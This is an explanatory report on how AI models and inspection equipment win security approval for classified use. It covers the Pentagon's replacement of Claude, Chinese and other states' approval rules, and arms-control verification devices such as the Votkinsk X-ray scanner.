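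The kind of data a tool handles affects its approval more than the kind of tool. Analysts can often write a finished report so that the military may read it at the secret level, but the raw intercepts or images behind it are typically SCI because they can reveal how an agency collected them. Carroll expects dual approvals to become a more frequent bottleneck as the military feeds more raw intelligence into its systems. AI probably makes this more likely, since language models are most useful when there is too much raw material for people to read.

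Language models also make it harder to keep classified information separated. SCI is divided into compartments, and an analyst may have access to one but not another. If a model reads documents from two compartments, it could reveal information from one to a user cleared only for the other. The safest design checks the user's permissions before any document reaches the model, so the model receives only documents that the user is allowed to see.

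That design doesn't solve the problem Task Force Lima called "classification by aggregation", in which facts that are harmless on their own become sensitive together. A summary of 40 secret reports might reveal a top-secret operation, even though the user had permission to read all 40. The task force wanted more research on this. It also recommended ATOs that the whole Defense Department would accept, but tools would still have needed the intelligence agencies' approval.

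There are no good public figures for how long the second approval takes. It doesn't have to double the wait, because the two sides can use much of the same evidence. But an official who asks for one more test can hold up the whole system.

### The public record of classified deployments

In announcements about classified AI, "available" can mean that a model is installed but not yet approved, approved but not in use, or in use only for a trial. Task Force Lima tracked approvals with an internal dashboard, which listed the language-model platforms that had either a full ATO or an interim authorization to test, a temporary permission for trials.

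The first well-documented case is GPT-4 on Microsoft's top-secret cloud. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had spent 18 months on the project and that the model was running, although the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it. About 10,000 people could in theory have used it. Amazon listed two Claude models on its marketplace for intelligence agencies in June 2024. That November, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that Claude was running in Palantir's IL6 environment.

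The later entries come mostly from remarks by officials and suppliers. Michael told Vincent and other reporters in September 2026 that users of Maven, Palantir's military software, had found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

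| Model | Where | Public release | Classified availability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Microsoft's top-secret cloud | 14 March 2023 | Early May 2024 (running, not yet accredited) | Nearly 14 months |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Amazon's marketplace for intelligence agencies | 4 March 2024 | 26 June 2024 (listed) | Nearly 4 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Palantir's platform on Amazon's cloud (IL6) | 20 June 2024 | 7 November 2024 (announced) | About 4½ months |
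| GPT-4o | Microsoft's top-secret cloud | 13 May 2024 | January 2025 (authorized) | About 8 months |
| Claude Gov | Contractors' platforms | None, government only | March 2025 | Does not apply |
| Claude Mythos | National Security Agency, network not public | After 1 May 2026 | By 1 May 2026 (reported) | In use before release |
| ChatGPT, version not public | Maven | Not public | By 10 September 2026 | Not public |
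| Grok, version not public | Maven | Not public | By 10 September 2026 | Not public |
| Google model and Nemotron, versions not public | Pentagon systems, probably Maven | Not public | By 11 October 2026 | Not public |
| Products from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection | IL6 and IL7, under the May 2026 agreements | Not public | Not public | Not public |

SpaceX also signed one of the May agreements. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, notes that SpaceX now includes xAI, so its agreement presumably covers Grok.

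The four lags in the table depend heavily on how much of the hosting already existed. Microsoft began its project before GPT-4 was public and had to prepare a place to run it. Claude went into an environment that Palantir had already got approved, so it reached the secret level in about four and a half months. A higher classification does not always mean a longer wait, since ChatGPT's model was nearly six months old when it entered the Pentagon's unclassified portal in 2026.

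The public record does not show whether classified users now get models sooner than they did in 2024, because officials have described the newer deployments without naming versions or start dates. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos is the most striking exception to the usual delay, and it suggests that an agency can get a model very early if it wants it badly enough.

Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported in mid-February that Claude was the only AI model available in the military's classified systems. This appears to contradict Microsoft's earlier announcements of approval for its OpenAI service, on the top-secret cloud in January 2025 and at IL6 that April. Most likely, no military program had yet built the OpenAI models into a working system with its own ATO, although intelligence agencies may have been using them. If so, at least ten months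 passed between the approval of the models' IL6 hosting and their first military use. A defense official told Defense One (2026) that Claude was the only model on the classified networks partly because Anthropic's tools were the easiest to deploy.

### How long it took to replace Claude

The Pentagon had to end this dependence on Claude quickly after its dispute with Anthropic over contract terms. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company six months to hand its work over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, Scientific American reported.

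The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that many Pentagon staff and contractors did not want to switch from Claude, which they considered better than the alternatives. By 19 March, some were again doing by hand work that Claude had done for them, such as searching large datasets. An official quoted in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) called the change wasteful but said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

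In early June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael gave his estimate of about 90% on 10 September, 195 days after Hegseth's order. If "months ago" for the Maven work meant at least two months, Maven switched within about four and a half months of the order.

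On 11 October, 226 days after the order, Sankar said on CBS that Claude had "already been replaced", with no operational impact.

The migration was therefore probably complete by then, at least on Palantir's software. Sankar is well placed to know about Maven, but his company sells it and has a reason not to publicize problems. The department does not appear to have confirmed that every classified system had stopped using Claude. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was reportedly using Mythos two months after the ban, and it is unclear whether Michael or Sankar counted it. Sankar's claim of no operational impact is also hard to reconcile with March reports of staff working by hand, unless he meant only military operations or the later stages of the change.

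### Why it was faster than expected

In March, Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told reporters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. The Pentagon finished most of the work in a little over six months.

Saunders may still have been right about the case he described. Maven kept its network, data and users while Palantir changed the model it used. Sankar said that people who build applications on the platform choose their models. Engineers who swap a model inside such a system, instead of replacing the whole system, can keep most of the security work that officials have already approved, including the login checks and the records of who saw what.

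The replacement suppliers, OpenAI, Google and xAI, had held Pentagon contracts since mid-2025, and some of their products already had approved classified hosting. The department had been arguing with Anthropic since the autumn, so officials had months to think about alternatives before Hegseth gave the order.

Hegseth's order also reversed officials' usual incentives, because a delay would have defied the secretary, and staff plainly understood the danger to their careers.

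It is harder to know whether officials checked the new models properly. People familiar with the work told Defense One in February that the military would have to validate again that the replacements behaved as expected, but the department has published no results. Michael's report that Maven users prefer ChatGPT is weak evidence, because he was defending his own decision and users can prefer a model that makes more mistakes.

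The quality of those checks matters because Maven is used to plan strikes. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. If his figures are right, far fewer people can notice a new model's mistakes.

The next replacement may be quicker still, because the Department of War is trying to build an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock".

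A new kind of tool would have few of these advantages. The Pentagon replaced one language model with another that did much the same job, and officials already had a good idea of what to ask about it. Anthropic spent 18 months getting its clearance, and Microsoft spent 18 months preparing GPT-4. For a tool with no approved predecessor, those periods are better guides than the seven months it took to remove Claude. Both companies were also American, and neither had to ask an authorizing official to trust software that a rival government had helped write.

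## How China and other states approve AI for security use

A tool shared with China would also need approval from Chinese officials. China publishes the main laws that govern such approvals but almost nothing about how long they take, and its rules for military networks are largely secret.

### Classified systems in China

The main statute is the Law on Guarding State Secrets. The revised text, given in full in Xinhua's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法* (2024), took effect on 1 May 2024. It divides secrets into three grades and requires computer systems that handle them to have protection that matches the grade. Each system must pass an inspection before use, and its operators must reassess the risks regularly.

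The State Council, China's cabinet, detailed the procedure in regulations that took effect in September 2024. A body set up or authorized by the national secrecy administration tests the system. A secrecy department at city level or higher then reviews the results and decides whether the system may operate. Systems of the highest grade need a risk assessment at least once a year and the others at least every two years. A system also needs a new assessment if a change in its grade, users or surroundings could create new risks. The police and state security agencies have separate rules for testing and review.

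Like the American process, the Chinese one moves from assessment to decision to monitoring. But while American authorizing officials are meant to weigh the mission as well as the risk, a Chinese secrecy department checks a system against a standard and, at least on paper, has no duty to consider how much the system is needed.

Neither the law nor the regulations set a time limit for this review, although they do require secrecy officials to decide within ten working days whether an unclear case counts as a state secret. Other Chinese rules may limit the time for the final decision on a system, but those limits would probably not cover the testing and repairs that come first.

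It is also unclear how much of this applies to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The law leaves the detailed rules for the armed forces to the Central Military Commission, which commands them. The commission must base its rules on the same law, so they probably resemble the civilian ones. But its procedure for approving an AI tool does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell which officer signs the approval or how long a unit waits for it.

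### Other networks, encryption and hardware

Networks that hold no state secrets come under a separate scheme called multi-level protection, which the police supervise. Under its founding rules, which DigiChina translated as *Management Rules for Multi-Level Protection of Information Security* (2007), operators place their own systems in one of five tiers according to the harm that destroying the system would cause. A system belongs in the third tier or above if its destruction would harm national security. Third-tier systems need an outside assessment every year and fourth-tier systems every six months.

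Under these rules, the operator of a new system in the second tier or above must register it with the police within 30 days after it starts running, and the police then have ten working days to issue a certificate or ask for corrections. By then the system is already in use and the operator has done the security work, so the ten days are not comparable to the months an American authority to operate takes. New technical standards extended the scheme to cloud computing in 2019, and some of the procedure may have changed since 2007.

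China has a separate regulator for encryption, the State Cryptography Administration. Chinese law defines "commercial cryptography" as encryption for information that is not a state secret, and the state controls encryption for secrets more tightly. The administration's *商用密码应用安全性评估管理办法* (2023) requires operators of important networks to build in commercial cryptography from the planning stage and have it assessed regularly. Assessors accredited by the administration check whether the encryption follows Chinese rules and whether it works.

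The Cyberspace Administration of China reviews chatbots and other generative AI services before companies offer them to the public. This is the Chinese AI approval best known abroad, but it is probably irrelevant to most military tools because the agency's 2023 rules exempt organisations that use such models only internally.

Chinese officials consistently prefer domestic technology. China Daily's *New regulations to help protect State secrets* (2024) describes the revised secrecy law as emphasizing "technological self-reliance". Under the 2007 rules, security products for third-tier systems must come from Chinese-owned companies and use Chinese intellectual property in their core technology, and the maker must declare that it has left no back doors. In March 2024 the Financial Times reported that new purchasing guidelines would phase American processors and Microsoft's Windows out of government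 computers. The government's list of approved processors and operating systems contained only Chinese products.

China's military, the PLA, prefers Chinese hardware but makes exceptions for AI chips. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Its report, carried by the Taipei Times (2025), found that the PLA and its affiliates were still using and seeking chips from the American company Nvidia, including models under US export controls. BusinessWorld's version adds that they were also seeking chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Reuters could not determine whether the military had bought the Nvidia chips before the controls began. Either way, the PLA seems willing to use foreign hardware when it is much better than the Chinese alternative.

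### Becoming a military supplier

China requires approval for the company as well as its product. To build classified systems or develop weapons, a company must obtain a secrecy qualification from the secrecy authorities, who sometimes act with other departments. The company must have existed in China for at least a year, and employees who do secret work must normally be Chinese nationals. So an American engineer could not help maintain a tool on such a system without special permission.

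Equipment contractors go through a separate review of whether they are fit to supply the military. BMCA, a Beijing association for cooperation between civilian and military industry, has published standards for consultants who guide companies through each process. BMCA's *武器装备科研生产单位保密资格认定咨询服务规范* (2022) covers the secrecy qualification, and BMCA's *装备承制单位资格审查咨询服务规范* (2022) covers the contractor review. That companies pay for this help suggests the paperwork is difficult.

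| Chinese approval | Who decides | Published duration |
|---|---|---|
| Classified civilian system | Secrecy department at city level or higher, after testing | No limit in the law or its regulations |
| Unclassified network, second tier or above | Operator chooses the tier, police check it | Ten working days, after the system is running |
| Commercial cryptography | Accredited assessors, under the State Cryptography Administration | No public average |
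| Company's secrecy qualification | Secrecy department, sometimes with others | No limit in the law or its regulations |
| AI tool on a military network | Officials acting under Central Military Commission rules | Not public |

### How fast has the PLA adopted DeepSeek?

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its R1 language model on 20 January 2025. R1's weights are open, so military contractors could start installing it immediately. This makes R1 a good test of how quickly the PLA can adopt a new model.

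Most of the evidence comes from tenders, the documents in which PLA units ask companies for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Many gave the supplier only three to six months after signing the contract to finish the work. The budgets were mostly small and the researchers found no requests for major weapons, so they think many of the projects were trials or prototypes. Some requests were for DeepSeek's models, which suggests parts of the PLA were interested in them before R1 made the company famous.

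The three-to-six-month period is a deadline for delivery. It doesn't include the time a unit needs to get funding, or any security inspection between delivery and use. Six months after an on-time delivery, the unit could still be waiting for permission to connect the software. The closest American equivalent is a prototype contract from the Defense Innovation Unit, which also leaves the authority to operate for later.

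Demand continued after R1 came out. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identified dozens of PLA procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools within six months. According to The Jerusalem Post, Reuters counted a dozen tenders from 2025 that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen model, but could not verify all of them. The two counts may overlap.

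Researchers disagree about how much tenders can prove. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published in April 2026, cites requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek as evidence that the Chinese military is "actively adopting" commercial language models. Probasco and colleagues, at the same Georgetown University centre, caution that the requests do not show whether the PLA went on to use anything the projects produced. Their caution seems right, because a unit can ask for a tool, receive a poor one and abandon it without publishing anything.

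Contract awards are somewhat better evidence, since a supplier has promised to do the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024, which went to 1,560 organisations. Eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned firms or research institutes with defence ties. Among organisations that won at least two contracts, however, newer kinds of supplier won 764 contracts in total, more than either of those groups. Two-thirds of these suppliers were founded after 2010, but CSET still found barriers for small, young companies. One may be that many tenders required bidders to have operated for at least three years.

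Announcements can make adoption look faster than it is. In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek, according to Reuters. Engineers had evidently connected the model within weeks of R1's release, but a company can unveil a vehicle without getting it approved for a military network. Reuters could not confirm that all the products it had read about existed.

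Few reports describe actual use. Notebookcheck, a technology news site that relied on Chinese media, reported in March 2025 that PLA hospitals and other support units were already using DeepSeek, mainly for healthcare and logistics. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, from June 2025, says only that the PLA had "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work.

If the hospital reports are accurate, some PLA staff had access to R1 about two months after its release. Gemini 3.1 Pro took about as long to reach everyone on GenAI.mil. The comparison is rough, because deploying a model in a few hospitals is a much smaller task than deploying one on a portal for three million people, and Google's hosting already had approval. Still, it gives little support to the idea that China is far ahead.

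The public record contains no comparable date for a Chinese model on a classified combat or intelligence network, and that record may be shrinking. Probasco and colleagues gave no links to the requests they quoted, partly because the documents were no longer online.

### Russia

Russia divides technical approval between two main agencies. The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC) certifies security products such as firewalls and secure operating systems. The Federal Security Service (FSB) certifies encryption, which generally uses Russian algorithms when it is for government use. The Ministry of Defence has its own certification system. Before an office can process state secrets, its installation must pass a further check, called attestation, even if the products in it are certified.

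FSTEC has begun to write rules for AI. Its requirements for government information systems, in force since March 2026, forbid operators to pass restricted information to a model's developer, even to improve the model. Russian suppliers often estimate that a product certificate takes six months to a year or more, but there seem to be no official averages.

Vladimir Putin ordered state bodies to stop using foreign software on critical infrastructure by January 2025. Astra Linux, an operating system certified for highly classified work, counts as domestic. A Russian company maintains it, but it is based on Debian, which volunteers around the world write. Russian officials evidently accepted foreign code that a Russian company controlled and Russian experts could read.

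Russian certification has also caused alarm in Washington. Reuters reported in 2017 that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let a Russian contractor examine the source code of ArcSight, a program the Pentagon used to detect attacks on its networks. The company wanted FSTEC's certificate so it could sell the program to Russian government customers. It said the review had taken place under its supervision and had put nobody at risk. Congress responded in 2018 by requiring the Pentagon's suppliers to disclose such reviews. The inspection Russia required had become a security concern for the United States, even though neither government had found a fault in the program.

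### Britain, NATO and Japan

Britain's Ministry of Defence replaced its reliance on one-off accreditation with Secure by Design in 2023. The senior person in charge of delivering a programme is now also responsible for its security risks throughout its life. This could remove the incentive to delay that Carroll describes in the United States, but it also removes some of the independence that protects against a rushed decision. The ministry does not appear to have published figures on whether approvals have become faster. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, remains the national authority on cyber security and encryption.

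Britain also made an unusually thorough attempt to establish whether it could trust equipment from a rival state. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre near Oxford where vetted staff examined its telecoms products for security flaws. Huawei paid for the centre, and British officials later led its oversight board. The staff had access to source code, but for years they struggled to confirm that British networks ran the same code. In 2018 the board said it could offer only limited assurance. In 2020 the government banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment and ordered its removal by 2027, mainly because new American sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers. After a decade of inspection, Britain still had no approval that would remain valid if the components changed.

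NATO requires accreditation for any system that handles its classified information, and its Military Committee approves encryption for the more sensitive grades. In April 2025 NATO's military headquarters announced that it had bought a version of Palantir's Maven six months after setting out the requirement. It called this one of the fastest purchases in the alliance's history and planned to start using the software within 30 days. NATO has 32 members, but it can evidently buy a product quickly when the United States already uses it.

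Japan is more open about how long its process takes than any of these. According to ATLA's *事業者の適合性等の手続フロー*, a flow chart from the defence ministry's acquisition agency, officials take several months to check a company's documents and, once they have them all, about three months to clear the company to handle specially designated secrets. Vetting its staff takes about seven months. A newcomer going through these stages in order could wait about a year before its engineers saw any secret data, and its tool would still need approval. These are standard processing times, and actual cases can take longer, but publishing them does not seem to have endangered Japan's secrets.

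### Do authoritarian states approve faster?

The usual argument is that China's leaders can order an approval and nobody can refuse, and some evidence supports it. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts over contract terms, which a Chinese AI company would be very unlikely to try with its own military. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work. The short delivery deadlines in PLA tenders and the quick adoption of DeepSeek in military hospitals are consistent with the argument.

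But a leader's order can also speed up decisions in a democracy, as Hegseth's order to remove Claude did. In both countries, cases tend to move fastest when senior people care about them. An ordinary Chinese unit that wants software to sort maintenance reports can't count on Xi Jinping's attention.

Chinese officials also have reasons to be cautious. The secrecy law sets penalties for those responsible for serious leaks, but not for those who approve a system slowly, so a secrecy official has much the same incentive to delay as an American one. Corruption investigations have probably added to the caution. Li Shangfu, who ran the PLA's equipment department and later became defence minister, was expelled from the Communist Party in 2024 for taking and offering bribes. An officer who saw that happen might well want more signatures before buying from an unfamiliar company.

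Some of China's apparent speed may come from offices skipping the review, which makes deployment faster but doesn't show that approval is faster. Under the 2024 regulations, if a leak occurs, officials can be punished for running a classified system without the required review and ignoring an order to correct this. The drafters presumably expected some offices to do so.

Open weights may explain differences in approval times better than the form of government does. A PLA unit can install DeepSeek on its own server, whereas the Pentagon had to wait for a supplier to build a separate government cloud for ChatGPT. American agencies can get the same advantage from open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

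The evidence supports only the claim that PLA units can quickly buy and try a Chinese open-weight model for low-risk work. It is unknown whether they can get one approved for a classified network faster than the Pentagon can. Even if they can, much of that speed would be lost for a verification tool with American chips or code, because Chinese officials would have to examine foreign components that their rules generally discourage them from using.

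## How rival states have approved shared inspection equipment

From the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, let each other's inspectors bring detectors, cameras and a giant X-ray machine to some of their most sensitive military sites. The inspected state had to approve each device first. It had much the same reasons to hesitate as an authorizing official, but it also knew that a rival had built the device or would rely on its results.

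### Two checks that get in each other's way

Suppose a state declares that a sealed container holds plutonium from a nuclear weapon, and foreign inspectors want to measure the radiation from it. The raw measurements could reveal how the weapon was designed, so the inspected state, or host, won't share them. The usual solution is an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that keeps the raw data inside the measuring device and releases only what both sides have agreed to share. For example, a green light might mean that the container holds more than a certain amount of plutonium.

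The host worries that the device might leak its secrets, perhaps through a hidden transmitter, and checks for this in a process called host certification. The inspectors worry that the host has rigged the green light to come on whatever is in the container. They use inspector authentication to check that the device gives accurate results and hasn't been altered. The information barrier makes authentication harder because it hides the data that could expose a fake.

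Host certification is closely related to an authority to operate. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, define it as an assessment of the security controls in an information system, "made in support of security accreditation". The three researchers worked at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In their slides, they credit the definition to FIPS 200, the US standard for minimum security in federal information systems. A host's experts therefore do much the same job as the assessor in step 4 of the Risk Management Framework. Inspector authentication has no close equivalent in that framework, because an American assessor doesn't normally suspect the system's owner of rigging it to deceive the government.

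Checking a device is fairly easy if only one side needs to do it. When both do, each wants to be the last to examine it in private. The inspectors could add a transmitter while they have the device, so the host would want to certify it again afterward. But the host could swap a chip during that second check, so the inspectors would then want to start over.

Brotz argues in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that whoever last had sole control of a device counts as its provider. If the host buys an ordinary commercial detector and has it waiting for the inspectors, they should trust it no more than one the host built.

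### The Los Alamos method

MacArthur and colleagues propose a way to give each side a last private look, using several identical copies:

1. **Joint development.** Engineers from both states design the device together and cooperate as far as possible on building and testing it. Each state keeps a reference copy.
2. **Host certification.** The host examines several copies and approves them all.
3. **Random selection.** The inspectors pick one copy to use and at least one to take home. The rest go into storage under both sides' seals.
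4. **Off-site authentication.** At home, the inspectors take their copy apart and compare it with the agreed design.
5. **Joint functional testing.** Both sides test the other chosen copy at the host's site.
6. **Use.** The inspectors carry out the inspection with that copy.

The host is the last to privately examine the copy that the inspectors use, and the inspectors then privately examine another copy that should be identical. During its examination, the host can't know which copy will be used for the inspection, so it can't safely alter only that one.

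The protection depends on how many copies there are and how many the inspectors dismantle. Suppose the host secretly alters five of ten copies in step 2. The inspectors use one copy and dismantle another, and they always recognise an altered copy when they dismantle it. The chance that they use an altered copy is 5 in 10. Five of the remaining nine copies are then clean, so the chance that they dismantle a clean one is 5 in 9. Multiplying the two gives a 28% chance that the inspectors use an altered copy without detecting the tampering.

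| Copies | Altered by the host | Dismantled by inspectors | Chance of catching the host | Chance that an altered copy is used and nobody finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 28% |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 30% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 92% | 6% |

If the host alters one copy and the inspectors dismantle one, their chance of catching the alteration falls from 50% with two copies to 10% with ten. The host's chance of benefiting falls just as far, and if it alters more copies to improve its odds, it is more likely to be caught. Dismantling more copies always helps the inspectors. If the host altered one copy in ten before each of five inspections, and the inspectors dismantled three each time, they would have an 83% chance of catching it at least once.

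These figures hold only if nobody touches the selected copy between the choice and the inspection. The inspectors must ensure this inside a building that the host controls, so they depend on seals and on enclosures that reveal tampering. MacArthur and colleagues admit that random selection can be cumbersome and expensive, and that its practical details "are not well understood".

Functional testing is also difficult. A realistic test of a warhead detector needs kilograms of nuclear material, which belongs to the host. The inspectors would like to use a sample that the host can't identify, but the researchers find it hard to see how anyone could put one in place without the host knowing which it was. An electronic generator could imitate the signals from a sample, but it wouldn't test the detectors themselves.

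The method also depends on both states sincerely wanting the agreement to work, and MacArthur and colleagues set aside cases where one does not. That is a reasonable assumption for two governments that have just signed a treaty, but a less safe one ten years later, after a change of leaders.

### What kind of device can pass

The two sides' design rules are nearly the same. The device should be simple, consist of separate modules and do nothing beyond its agreed task. Neither side may include a "black box", meaning any part the other cannot fully understand, and neither may keep secret keys in the device. The documentation should be complete enough for an independent group to build a copy. Because inspectors take one copy home, the device must hold no secrets when it is off.

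Either side can veto the design, so on every point the device has to satisfy whichever side is stricter. MacArthur and colleagues write in their slides that a design has to suit the country where inspectors will use it, because secrecy rules and building requirements differ. A jointly designed device that American officials had approved for an American site might therefore still need changes before it could enter a Russian one.

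Software makes these rules harder to follow. Brotz, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, points out that inspectors can often check a simple device by looking at it or X-raying it, but they can't see what a program does. If they trust one copy of a program, they can compare another with it bit by bit. But someone must first establish that the trusted copy does everything the two states agreed and nothing else, at every stage from the written requirements to the finished chip. Many of the tools for this did not exist when Brotz wrote in 2019. The rules therefore favour a neutron counter over almost anything with complicated software, especially a language model.

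In December 2015, Marleau explained both checks to a joint meeting of American and Chinese arms-control experts in Beijing (*Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*). There is no public sign that the Chinese government has adopted the method.

### The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty came into force on 1 June 1988. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which a factory in the closed city of Votkinsk was still assembling. The two looked alike in their canisters and left the factory in similar railcars. But the SS-25's second stage was 3.07 metres long, 20 centimetres longer than the SS-20's, so inspectors who could see inside a canister could tell the missiles apart.

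Soviet negotiators had proposed letting American inspectors use sensors and imaging devices at the factory, according to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans chose CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar to pass through.

The inspectors arrived in July 1988 and by the following June were using closed-circuit television, traffic gates and infrared sensors, but they did not yet have the scanner. FAS records that Soviet officials still had to approve its technical documents, Soviet engineers had to finish the building for it, and the Americans had to deliver and test it. Soviet officials would then have to approve the equipment and its operating procedures. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported in June that the inspectors would have the scanner "soon".

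The last of the scanner's modules was in place by mid-November. On 21 December the two governments signed a memorandum setting detailed rules for the inspections, including the scanner's requirements and installation. The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990, tested it and declared the scanner ready.

In late February Soviet officials raised new objections about joint operating procedures, X-ray safety and the storage of data on magnetic tape. The objection to the tapes presumably concerned host certification, since a tape could carry more information out of the country than the treaty was meant to allow. The American commander replied that the treaty and the December memorandum already authorized the scanner and its procedures, but the Soviet officials disagreed.

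On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and the Soviet side would not let it go through the scanner. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building under American observation while their governments discussed the problem. On 9 March Soviet officials moved it out, and two more missile cars left unscanned the same day. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts sent by the two governments then spent five days at the factory and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without making the scanner less useful. The scanner was working by the end of March, FAS reports.

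The scanner took 22 months from the treaty's entry into force, but only about 100 days from the memorandum. Much of the time before the memorandum went on construction, shipping and negotiation. Lifflander (2015), writing in The Moscow Times, says that the scanner was the only part of the treaty's verification to run late, and blames the delay on the scanner's technical complexity and the long process of settling details. Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty used the delay as evidence that nobody could verify an agreement with Moscow.

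The treaty kept working during the wait because the inspectors had other methods. They could measure the railcars by hand and, eight times a year, have a canister opened to look inside. Soviet inspectors at the matching American site, a rocket motor factory in Magna, Utah, began work on 5 July 1988 with a tape measure and a measuring rod. A rod has no room for a hidden transmitter, and its owner can't easily rig it to give a false length.

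### Radiation detectors under START and New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, let inspectors use neutron detectors to check whether certain cruise missiles and their containers gave off the radiation expected of a nuclear warhead. The two sides agreed on an unusually exact procedure, with deadlines, for approving these detectors. They set it out in *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, an agreement reached in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which handled the treaty's practical problems.

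The inspecting state first gave the host a sample of each piece of equipment, except the radioactive calibration source, to examine or buy. The host had 30 days to say whether it would permit that model. The inspecting state then brought working sets to the airport or other point of entry, and the host had five days to examine them. Its experts could partly dismantle the sets, but only while the inspectors watched and without damaging anything. The inspectors could test the equipment afterwards to make sure it still worked.

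Up to three sets then stayed at the point of entry in tamper-proof containers that the inspecting state supplied. When an inspection team arrived, it could look for signs of tampering, choose a set and spend up to four hours checking that it worked. If none worked, the team could use a spare it had brought. The host could examine the spare, but could not delay the inspection by more than 12 hours to do so.

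These rules deal with the problem of last access quite well. The host gets a sample to study at length, but may open the sets meant for actual use only in front of the inspectors. The inspectors can then choose among sets that both sides have seen. During the inspection, the host's escorts took the measurements and the inspectors observed.

The equipment was simple enough to make this possible. The escorts first measured the background radiation, then set the threshold at the average count plus four times its square root. A background of 100 counts gave a threshold of 140. Random counts typically vary by about the square root of their average, so a missile with no warhead would very rarely exceed the threshold by chance. The inspectors could check the arithmetic on a pocket calculator, and the agreement listed the permitted models.

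Approving a new model could take up to 30 days, and approving a new set up to five. There seems to be no public record of how often the two sides met these limits, which also exclude the time diplomats needed to agree on the procedure and the list. Because the list named particular models, replacing old equipment required another agreement. An earlier agreement had already rewritten part of the list, and in June 2005 the parties signed Agreement 54, "Replacement of Radiation Detection Equipment", according to Scoop's *JCIC-XXVII*, which reproduces an American diplomatic cable.

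Inspectors under New START, which replaced the treaty in February 2011, also used radiation detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were. There appear to be no public figures on how long each side took to approve the detectors.

New START also required agreements about equipment for playing back telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. On 7 February 2012, a year after the treaty took effect, its joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission (2012), agreed on how to demonstrate this equipment. The rules for acquiring it followed on 21 September, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *Bilateral Consultative Commission Agreement Number 3* (2012). These dates don't show how long approval took, because the first demonstrations had already taken place.

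### Aircraft and cameras under Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, allowed its members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph it. The treaty limited how much detail the cameras could capture, so other members had to certify each type of aircraft and its sensors before any flights, and every member had to consent. Working groups of experts handled technical questions, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

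The best-documented dispute is over Russia's Tu-214ON. The aircraft carried a digital camera that the members had approved in 2016 for two other Russian aircraft, but a new aircraft needed its own certification, much as a new mission needs a new authority to operate. Russia began the process in May 2018, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights*. From 2 to 11 September, 72 experts from 23 countries examined the aircraft at an airfield near Moscow, the Russian news agency TASS reported.

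On the last day, 22 of the 23 delegations agreed to certify it. The United States refused and gave no explanation. The head of the Russian delegation's parent agency said the American delegate had cited "direct instructions from Washington". A week later Andrea Thompson, a senior State Department official, told senators the government had needed to consult more technical experts but did not say what about. The United States announced its approval the next day and formally gave it on 24 September (Reif, 2018, *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*).

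Certification took four to five months, including the 13 days of the American refusal. The State Department later said that a thorough review had shown the aircraft met all the treaty's requirements. Experts may have resolved a doubt in those 13 days, but a political decision seems at least as likely, because the camera was already approved, the other delegations were satisfied and the order to refuse came from Washington.

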